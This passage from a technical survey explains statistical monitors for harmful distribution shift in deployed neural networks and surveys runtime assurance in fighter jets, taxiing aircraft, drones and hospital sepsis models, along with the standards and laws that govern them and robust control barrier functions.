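Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the original risk, *ε*<sub>tol</sub> is the tolerance, and *R̄<sub>t</sub>* is the running risk, the average expected loss over the first *t* predictions in use. Nobody knows the two risks exactly, so the test works with bounds:

1. Before deployment, engineers use labelled examples held out from training to calculate an upper bound *U* on the original risk.
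2. In use, the monitor updates a lower bound *L<sub>t</sub>* on the running risk as labels arrive.
3. It raises an alarm when *L<sub>t</sub>* > *U* + *ε*<sub>tol</sub>.

If both bounds are correct and the shift is harmless, then *L<sub>t</sub>* ≤ *R̄<sub>t</sub>* ≤ *R*<sub>0</sub> + *ε*<sub>tol</sub> ≤ *U* + *ε*<sub>tol</sub>, so no alarm occurs. A false alarm can therefore occur only if at least one bound fails. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, which holds at all times at once with a chosen probability. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

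Suppose a network errs on 5% of 2,000 holdout examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound that lies above the observed rate by

√(ln(1/0.025)/(2 · 2,000)) ≈ 0.03

So the original error rate is at most about 8%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound passes about 13%.

If the error rate is 20% from the first day, the lower bound has to come within 7 points of it. A Hoeffding bound for a single check needs about 380 labelled predictions to get that close, and one that holds at all times needs more. If the error rate rises only to 12%, the monitor will probably never raise an alarm, although 12% is more than 5 points above the original rate. Engineers can narrow this gap with more holdout data, since 20,000 examples reduce the margin to 1 point. They can also use bounds that exploit the low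 variance of rare errors. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, such bounds detected more harmful shifts and did so earlier.

The test assumes only that the loss has a known range and that the observations are independent, though their distribution may keep changing. In an experiment on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points, the only corruption shown that was consistently harmful was moving the digit within the image, which is arguably the mildest of them to a person. In another experiment, the researchers added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored how often a prediction set missed the correct class. Only the densest fog consistently raised that rate by more than the allowed 5 points.

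The running risk can hide a recent decline in performance after a long good period. Suppose the network makes 10,000 predictions with a 5% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 25%. The running rate passes 10% only after another 3,300 predictions and 13% after about 6,700. To react faster, engineers can start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. But this procedure controls only the average time until a false alarm, called the average run length.

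### Betting against a fixed ceiling

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the running average. They compare it with a fixed ceiling *ε*, so the monitor does not need an estimate of the original risk. As in the previous section, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1, but now bets on the network's losses *z* directly:

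*M<sub>t</sub>* = (1 + *λ*<sub>1</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub> − *ε*)) · … · (1 + *λ<sub>t</sub>*(*z<sub>t</sub>* − *ε*))

The betting rate *λ<sub>t</sub>* may depend only on earlier losses. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/*δ*, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to *δ*.

With a ceiling of 10% and a betting rate of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower error rates, the gambler loses on average. At an error rate of 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 16% per prediction and reaches 100 after about 30 predictions. The betting rate must stay below 1/*ε*, which is 10 here, because a single correct prediction at that rate would wipe out the gambler's wealth.

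Timans and colleagues raise the betting rate the further recent losses rise above the ceiling, and stop betting when their average is below it. Their bound on the detection delay still grows with the length of the normal period. They shorten the delay by using only the most recent observations, but warn that this makes false alarms more likely.

Researchers tested the betting method on a detector of unfamiliar images. They gave it CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with a growing share of pictures of house numbers, and set a 10% ceiling on its error rate. They ran a separate test for each possible detection threshold and discarded thresholds that exceeded the ceiling. As the share of house numbers grew, fewer thresholds remained, and eventually none did, which indicated that the model itself needed an update. A simpler monitor, which raised an alarm as soon as the observed average error passed 10%,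 produced too many false alarms. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit but took longer to react. That limit applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover an engineer who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

### Adapting to mild shifts

WATCH, the monitor of Prinster and colleagues, is based on conformal test martingales, the betting tests that rank each new score among earlier ones. Here the score is the size of the prediction error, so WATCH also needs labels. It tries to avoid unnecessary alarms by adjusting to changes in the inputs:

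1. The main test ranks each new error among the calibration errors and bets on the resulting *p*-values.
2. A second test looks only at the inputs and measures how far each new one lies from its nearest neighbours in the earlier data.
3. When the second test has collected enough evidence of a change, a small classifier learns to distinguish new inputs from old ones. WATCH uses it to estimate how much more or less frequent each kind of input has become.
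4. The main test weights the calibration errors accordingly. The *p*-value is then the total weight of the errors that are at least as large as the new one.

Suppose 90 of a hospital's 100 calibration patients are young and 10 are old, and the network always makes larger errors on old patients. If half of the new patients are old, the average *p*-value falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and a gambler who bets on small *p*-values makes money. WATCH can prevent this by counting each old calibration patient five times and each young one 0.56 times, so that each group has half the total weight. The average *p*-value then returns to 0.5, and the gambler no longer makes money on average.

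In this example, the network's average error has risen, but WATCH raises no alarm. It uses the same weights to widen its prediction sets, so doctors get less precise predictions that still contain the correct answer at the target rate. If the new patients are much older than anyone in the calibration data, no weighting of that data can represent them, and the main test raises an alarm.

Comparing the two tests also helps to diagnose the cause:

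| Input-only test | Main test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| detects a change | no alarm | mild covariate shift, which WATCH has adapted to |
| detects a change | alarm | covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| detects no change | alarm | concept shift |

The diagnosis can be wrong if the inputs and the correct answers change together. Both tests may then detect a change, and WATCH would report an extreme covariate shift even if the concept shift caused most of the errors.

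Prinster and colleagues first tried WATCH on a harmless covariate shift in survey data on medical spending. The prediction sets kept containing the correct answer at least 90% of the time. The standard betting test still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not, and it narrowed its prediction sets. On photographs with altered brightness, the mildest alteration set off the standard test but not WATCH. WATCH did raise an alarm when the strongest alteration affected 70% of the images.

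They then simulated concept shifts in three datasets and compared WATCH with the risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied to the rate at which prediction sets miss the correct answer. The table shows the average number of observations between the shift and the alarm. In the first two columns of results, each monitor had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the last two, the average run length was 20,000 observations.

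| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk test, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Risk test, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1% limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast as the risk test. The standard betting test without reweighting was about as fast as WATCH, at 115, 192 and 170 observations, so the speed does not come from the reweighting. The betting tests are probably faster because they use the size of each error, while this risk test records only whether the prediction set missed the true value. The risk test also needs extra holdout data. Most of the difference in speed disappeared when the monitors controlled only the average run length.

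The risk test raises an alarm only if there is evidence that the risk has increased, whereas WATCH tests for any change in the errors that the inputs do not explain. Unusually small errors can count as evidence of such a change, as well as unusually large ones, so a concept shift that improved the predictions could also set WATCH off.

Prinster and colleagues later had to correct their theory. In earlier versions of the paper, they claimed that the weighted *p*-values are independent as long as nothing unexpected happens. The false-alarm guarantee requires this independence. While preparing the fifth version, they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory and found that the claim is not always true. They added the assumption that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The covariate shifts that WATCH is designed for always satisfy this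 assumption, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

### When the correct answers are missing

All these tests have to wait for labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that banks learn which card payments were fraudulent only after days or weeks, when customers report them, and that hospitals may wait months or years for an outcome. If a bank checks 10,000 payments a day and each label takes 30 days to arrive, a monitor that needs only 200 labels to detect a shift will raise its alarm about 300,000 payments after the shift begins.

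A monitor that does not use labels can react sooner, but it cannot detect every harmful shift. Suppose children make up 20% of a hospital's patients, and the sepsis network predicts that none of them will develop sepsis. Compare two possible worlds:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Children who develop sepsis | 2% | 30% |
| Network's error rate on children | 2% | 30% |
| Network's error rate on adults | 5% | 5% |
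| Overall error rate | 4.4% | 10% |

The difference is the new microbial strain from the first section. If children's records look the same on admission as before, the network receives the same inputs with the same frequencies in both worlds. Because the network is a fixed function, its outputs, confidence scores and internal activity also have the same distribution. A label-free monitor has nothing else to work with, so

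P(alarm in the second world) = P(alarm in the first world) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the monitor's limit on false alarms. With a limit of 1%, it has at most a 1% chance of ever detecting the strain. More data or a better algorithm cannot change this, because the argument applies to anything the monitor could compute from the inputs.

Solozobov found this blind spot in an experiment on about 590,000 payments, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected every shift that changed the inputs, but missed concept shifts that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a reason to cause such shifts, because they can avoid detection by making fraudulent payments look legitimate.

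### Assumptions in place of labels

A label-free monitor can detect that the inputs have changed, but it still has to determine whether the network now makes more errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this task as estimating both a model's current performance and how much each possible repair would improve it. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how the inputs relate to the correct answers.

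*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients would have flu, but with the usual symptoms. A monitor could then infer the rise in flu cases from the symptoms alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider such assumptions often unrealistic, since a mutation or a partly effective vaccine can change the symptoms too.

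Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. The second model does not have to be accurate, as long as it usually gives higher values to inputs with larger errors. The method works as follows:

1. On labelled calibration data, engineers choose one threshold for a large actual error and another for a large predicted error. Inputs above the second threshold are flagged.
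2. They measure how often the second model flags an input whose actual error is small.
3. In use, the monitor calculates the share of flagged inputs and subtracts the share of wrong flags measured in step 2. The result is an estimated lower limit on the share of large errors.
4. It raises an alarm when this estimate, after allowing for chance, exceeds the calibration level by more than the tolerance.

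Suppose the second model flagged 10% of all calibration inputs, made up of 8% with large errors and 2% with small ones. If it flags 25% of inputs after deployment, the monitor subtracts the 2% of wrong flags and reports that at least 23% of inputs have large errors. This result is valid only if wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of all inputs. If the shift has only caused the model to flag more inputs with small errors, the alarm is false.

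The assumption protects against false alarms but not against missed ones. In the hospital example, the new strain does not change the share of flagged records, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data. They trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to data from 2014 to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The assumption about wrong flags held in only about half the cases, but when it failed, the share of wrong flags often rose by less than one percentage point.

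Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, which trains a new classifier to agree with the original model on familiar data and disagree with it on new data. In the largest test, Detectron found 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method found 74%, with 4% false alarms.

The violations can be larger on images. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, added increasing noise to photographs and found that Amoukou and colleagues' assumption failed when they monitored the error rate. Their own monitor is for networks that keep adapting to unlabelled data during use. It flags inputs for which the network's output is uncertain, and its weaker assumption allows wrong flags to become more frequent if enough missed errors offset them. This assumption held in most of their tests, and under severe noise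 the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for four adaptation methods. It failed to raise an alarm under severe shifts for methods that adjust only the network's last layer. Flagging inputs by their distance from the nearest class in feature space worked better for these methods. The assumption failed throughout for a fixed network under severe noise. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels, so without labels there is no way to detect when the monitor's guarantee no longer holds.

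### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

Engineers can often obtain some true labels, for instance by paying an expert to check a few cases a day. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine these with many synthetic labels, which another model generates. In its simplest form, their estimate of the current risk is

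*R̂* = (average loss on unlabelled cases, using synthetic labels) + (average loss on labelled cases, using true labels) − (average loss on labelled cases, using synthetic labels)

The last two terms correct the bias of the synthetic labels. Suppose the error rate measured with synthetic labels is 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases that an expert has checked, the error rate is 9% with the synthetic labels and 12% with the true labels. The synthetic labels understate the error rate by 3 points on the checked cases, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%.

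This estimate is correct on average however bad the synthetic labels are, and good ones make it more precise. In the example, the standard error from the 100 true labels alone is about 3.2 percentage points. If the true and synthetic labels differ on whether the network erred in only five of the 100 cases, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The monitor uses these estimates in the risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, where greater precision allows the lower bound to pass the alarm threshold sooner. It also uses past data to set how much weight the synthetic labels get.

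Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The table shows when the risk passed the permitted level and when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Task | Risk passes permitted level | Alarm with true and synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

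On the photographs, the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the experiment. The synthetic labels shortened the detection delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Better labelling models shortened it more. In the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make these delays longer. The benefit may also shrink under concept shift, because a labelling model that learned the old relation between inputs and answers may repeat the deployed network's mistakes. Most of the evidence would then have to come from the true labels.

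The true labels also have to come from randomly chosen cases. If a bank investigates only the payments its network flags, it will find the legitimate payments that were wrongly flagged but not the frauds the network missed. The correction would then be biased, and the false-alarm guarantee would no longer apply.

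## What has monitoring achieved in aircraft, vehicles and hospitals?

Runtime monitors have saved lives in fighter jets, but they took over from human pilots rather than neural networks. Neural networks have flown real aircraft under the protection of monitors, but only in test flights. The evidence from cars and hospitals is less encouraging, because people learned of some of the best-known failures there through crashes or when staff noticed something wrong.

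### The ground-collision system on US fighter jets

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The US Air Force therefore fitted many of its F-16s with a system called Auto GCAS, and the F-35 received it in 2019. The monitor in such systems compares the aircraft's trajectory with the terrain, and when it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). This is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the advanced controller and the pull-up is the backup.

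The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports 12 saves, involving 13 pilots, on its page *Auto GCAS*. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which would be about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. A count of saves cannot confirm the 98% figure, because the missed-alarm rate also depends on how many aircraft crashed despite the system. Calculating the false-alarm rate would require a count of the pull-ups that pilots did not need.

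The designers of Auto GCAS limited false alarms by making the system take over late. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that it acts only after a human pilot would have acted, to avoid disrupting missions. An alert pilot who is flying low on purpose will already have pulled up by then, so if the aircraft is still heading for the ground, the pilot has probably lost control of it. The system contains no machine learning, and its task is unusually easy to model because the terrain does not move and engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls.

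### Learned pilots and barrier functions in a modified F-16

The US Air Force also tests new flight software on a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA. In September 2023, machine-learning algorithms flew this aircraft against a crewed F-16 in a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Over 21 test flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software, often retraining the algorithms overnight and flying them the next morning.

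Two protections stayed in place throughout. Safety pilots on board could disengage the algorithms, though Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has automatic "safety trips", which William Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current protect it very well and which he said the team had not changed. As in Sha's pendulum demonstration, these protections let the engineers rewrite the untested component freely. However, the safety trips may have activated at times when the pilots saw no need to step in, and the pilots' record does not show how often.

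Singletary and colleagues used the same aircraft to test a safety filter based on a control barrier function. Their filter, called Guardrails, builds its barrier function from an emergency manoeuvre, like the car's full braking. For an aircraft, this might be a return to level flight, and it has to end in a small set of states known to be safe. At each moment the filter simulates the manoeuvre for the next *T* seconds and computes

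*h<sub>I</sub>* = min(lowest safety margin during the manoeuvre, margin inside the small safe set at its end)

For example, an aircraft sinking at 50 m/s that can reduce its sink rate by 10 m/s every second loses 125 metres before it levels out. If it starts 200 metres above its permitted minimum, the margin is 75 metres.

The usual quadratic program also requires the gradient of this margin, which takes a lot of computation because an aircraft has so many state variables. Guardrails avoids the gradient by mixing the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's weight, *λ*, ranges from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does, and it rises as the aircraft approaches a limit.

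The US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a control barrier function, a filter that keeps an aircraft within set limits, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits covered g-forces, altitude and the edges of a permitted area. The pilots tried to break them, but the aircraft stayed within its limits every time. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence. Even if the scenarios had been drawn at random from real use, a filter that failed in 19% of cases would have had a 5% chance of passing all of them. Although the filter can supervise a neural network in the same way, these flights tested it only with human pilots.

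### Flights with small aircraft

NASA tested monitors on an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary commercial autopilot. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe what the monitors checked and which action each alarm triggered:

| Monitored | Alarm | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to buildings and trees | less than 50 feet | hover |
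| Battery | less than 200 seconds of flight left | land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link | lost | fly to an assigned landing point |
| Satellite navigation | too few satellites or too uncertain a position | land immediately |
| Permitted area | drone would fall outside it if it lost power | land immediately |

When several alarms sounded at once, the system chose the most urgent action. In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, it only recorded the action it would have taken. Once the engineers were satisfied with these records, they let the system command the autopilot in another 54 flights. Recording alarms first is an easy way to find false ones before they can disturb a flight.

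The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the engineers planned routes that would expose the drone to hazards. The flights therefore tested whether each hazard led to the right action, but they could not measure how often the monitors would miss an unplanned hazard.

Boeing has flown a learned collision-avoidance system on a Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a small neural network trained to steer around one other aircraft. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network kept a safe distance and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the other aircraft already too close. The researchers conclude that the network must not fly without a safety layer.

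Their design makes such a layer fairly easy to add. It turns the network's output into a list of 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds, which engineers or software can check before the aircraft follows it. An external monitor then tracks how far the aircraft strays from the plan, and requests a new plan or switches to a backup. The system flew at an airport in Washington State in 2021, but the paper's success rate comes from the simulator.

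### TaxiNet and the shadow of the aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that steers an aircraft along a runway. It uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Several teams have built monitors for it. Their results come from simulation, but they show in unusual detail how engineers can find a network's operating bounds.

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor learned from 500 simulated runs of an aircraft. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would mostly meet this requirement shortly afterwards, and trained a decision tree to predict the label. The tree used the weather, the time of day and the starting position, but not the camera image, because a monitor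 that relies on the same image as the network may fail when the network does.

The monitor raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft cast a shadow that confused the network. Alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud. But the aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markings 1,000 feet from the runway's start, where skid marks covered the centreline. The team added skid marks to the monitor's inputs. After ten time steps over skid marks, the new monitor handed control to a stand-in for a human driver, and it returned control to TaxiNet once the skid marks ended. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example runs but do not report how many alarms were correct.

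A team from NASA and Boeing combined two tools for the same task. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) first used a statistical program, SYSAI, to map the conditions in which taxiing fails. SYSAI chooses each new simulation where the outcome is hardest to predict, so it needs few runs to trace the boundary between success and failure. With a permitted deviation of 40 feet, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and later ones contained the shadow.

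The second tool, R2U2, uses this map during operation. It checks rules about how signals behave over time, so brief glitches do not trigger alarms. One rule tolerates an implausible output from the network for up to two seconds, and another raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off course for over 10 seconds.

He and colleagues also simulated dirt on the camera lens. A spot was harmless in much of the image but dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel, so a monitor that reacted to any spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms. Their monitor instead compares the dirt's position with the map and ignores spots in harmless places. The paper describes how to build the combined monitor but gives no false-alarm or missed-alarm rate.

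Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, checked the TaxiNet neural network with independent sensors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors. One estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, another found the centreline with conventional image processing, and a third used inertial sensors when the other two were unavailable. The system relied on the most certain estimate and ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

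In the demonstration, Collins used networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and then used to taxi at 4 p.m. It behaved unsafely without the monitors, but the aircraft stopped in time when they were running. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because a monitor only has to check whether the aircraft is still safely on the runway. Boeing (2025) has since tested automatic taxiing at a NASA site and expects pilots to watch the aircraft constantly, as they do with an autopilot.

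### Cars and hospitals

The documented record of Tesla's visibility monitor on public roads consists of the crashes described in the first section. Because it leaves out every occasion on which the monitor warned the driver in time, it cannot provide a missed-alarm rate, and neither can the list of Auto GCAS saves, which leaves out the failures.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-alert model in April 2020 because drift was causing spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee decided to switch the model off within weeks of the pandemic reaching the state. The shift was sudden and its cause was well known, which made it much easier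 to recognise than a gradual change.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. A monitor could have detected this change without labels. But sicker patients would also have triggered more alerts, so correct diagnoses would be needed to measure how much of the rise came from errors.

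A model can also perform poorly in a hospital from the start, without any drift. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the same product on 38,455 hospital stays. The probability that a patient with sepsis got a higher score than one without was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% reported by the developer and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. The stays ended in October 2019, but the results appeared in June 2021, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model. Comparing new data only with earlier data from the same hospital would not have revealed the problem, because the model had never performed well there.

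Formal checks on clinical AI may be rare after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system afterwards. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot easily check how it selected the studies. Hospitals may also have oversight that the published studies leave out, or may run statistical monitoring without involving clinicians. Still, the finding fits Harvey's warning in *Sharp focus* (2026) that a decline in a medical model can go unnoticed for months.

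### What standards and laws require

Aviation has the most specific standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, sets out how to build a monitored system around a component that engineers cannot certify in the usual way. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, still listed it as the current edition in June 2026. It requires four trustworthy parts:

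- an input manager that checks incoming data for consistency
- a safety monitor
- a recovery function, which corresponds to the backup controller
- a switch that selects whose commands the aircraft follows

The monitor's alarm threshold must lie within the limits the aircraft must never cross, and crossing those limits counts as a failure of the whole monitored system. The standard's guarantee covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can deal with it. The standard's worked examples include a ground-collision system and a machine-learning autopilot.

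F3269 is a voluntary standard written mainly for drones. When ASTM published it, regulators had no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components. Its authors expect it to help manufacturers gain approval and later update the uncertified component with less recertification. Companies are building to it. Logan (2025), of the defence company Shield AI, describes a monitor for the company's AI pilot that follows the standard and first flew on a Cessna 170 in June 2025.

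The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning since 2021. The second edition of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In this non-binding paper, EASA asks manufacturers to define the operational design domain and monitor whether inputs stay inside it. In November 2025, EASA released its first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI for comment.

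The EU AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. The article does not prescribe a statistical test, a maximum detection delay or a limit on false alarms. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty to many medical devices but leaves aircraft and cars to the laws of their own sectors. The draft United Nations rules described in the first section require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles in service.

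Under the AI Act's original timetable, the duty would have started in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Makers of medical devices already have a separate duty under European device law to track their products' performance after sale, whether or not they contain AI.

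The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to an event that anyone traces to the software. In January 2025, the agency issued draft guidance recommending that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how they will monitor performance after launch. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to detect and measure drift in real use. Harvey reports that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from the approval process to real-world use during 2026. He warns that this will benefit patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it.

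## Why do formal guarantees weaken when a network or its surroundings are not modelled?

A safety proof shows that a system stays safe if certain assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the system in use. Control engineers usually write their assumptions as explicit equations, such as the differential equations for a car's motion. Ullrich and colleagues point out that a neural network has no such description, because its behaviour is implicit in what it learned from data. Control theory's safety analysis therefore does not transfer directly to neural networks.

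Guarantees weaken when a proof depends on something that engineers have not modelled accurately, such as the road, the error of a camera network, or a pedestrian's reaction to the car. A network that only issues commands causes little difficulty, because a backup controller or a safety filter can handle any command in a known range.

### When the plant differs from its model

The car's barrier function from the earlier sections, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Suppose a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s². At 20 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, *h* is zero, so the certificate still counts the state as safe. But the car now needs 400/6 ≈ 66.7 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the obstacle at

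√(20² − 2 · 3 · 40) = √160 ≈ 12.6 m/s

or about 46 km/h, although the network, the filter and the brakes have all worked as designed.

A monitor could notice the error soon after braking starts. Under full braking *h* should stay constant, but on this road it initially falls at 8 metres per second. The warning would come too late, because the car should have started braking 26.7 metres earlier.

Robust barrier functions address this by adding an unknown disturbance *w* to the model:

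d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* + *p*(*x*)*w*

The term *p*(*x*) sets how strongly the disturbance affects each part of the state. The filter permits only commands that satisfy the barrier condition for every disturbance in a set *W*. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a model of this kind and assumes that *W* is bounded. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compares such assumptions to an operational design domain because they define the conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold.

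For the car, engineers might assume that the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² and use *h* = *d* − *v*²/6. At 20 m/s, the car then stays at least 66.7 metres from the obstacle, which is safe on the wet road but 26.7 metres more than it needs on a dry one. If ice reduces the braking to 1 m/s², a car that starts braking at 66.7 metres hits the obstacle at 16.3 m/s. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) proposes reducing excess caution like that on the dry road by learning the uncertain parameters during use. The car could estimate its grip from recent stops, for example, but the road may become more slippery after that.

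Some filters can be built without knowing how large the error will be. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a safety margin to the barrier condition:

∇*h* · (*f* + *gu*) ≥ −*αh* + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*y* + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*y*²

Here *y* is the size of ∇*h* · *g*, which measures how strongly the control action affects *h*. If the action that reaches the plant differs from the command by at most *γ*<sub>1</sub>, the original safe set stays invariant. If it differs by a larger amount *δ*, the system may leave that set, but *h* cannot fall below

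−(*δ* − *γ*<sub>1</sub>)²/(4*αγ*<sub>2</sub>)

For example, if *γ*<sub>1</sub> = 2, *γ*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *α* = 1, an error of 4 m/s² could put the car 1 metre short of its braking distance. Safety therefore degrades gradually, but engineers must know *δ* to calculate by how much.

Nanayakkara and colleagues show that any ordinary barrier function can be used in this way if the control action has no limits. But with the settings above, a car at 20 m/s on the edge of the safe set would have to brake at 11 m/s², more than twice what its brakes can deliver on a dry road, and a wet road lowers that limit further. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another filter that needs no explicit limit on the disturbance and tests it in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. Its proof, too, covers only bounded disturbances.

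### When a network estimates the state

The filter also needs to know the gap, and a car may get this from a camera network. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, showed how to allow for the network's errors. Their filter works with the estimated state *x̂* and requires

∇*h*(*x̂*) · (*f*(*x̂*) + *g*(*x̂*)*u*) − *ε*(*a* + *b*‖*u*‖) ≥ −*αh*(*x̂*)

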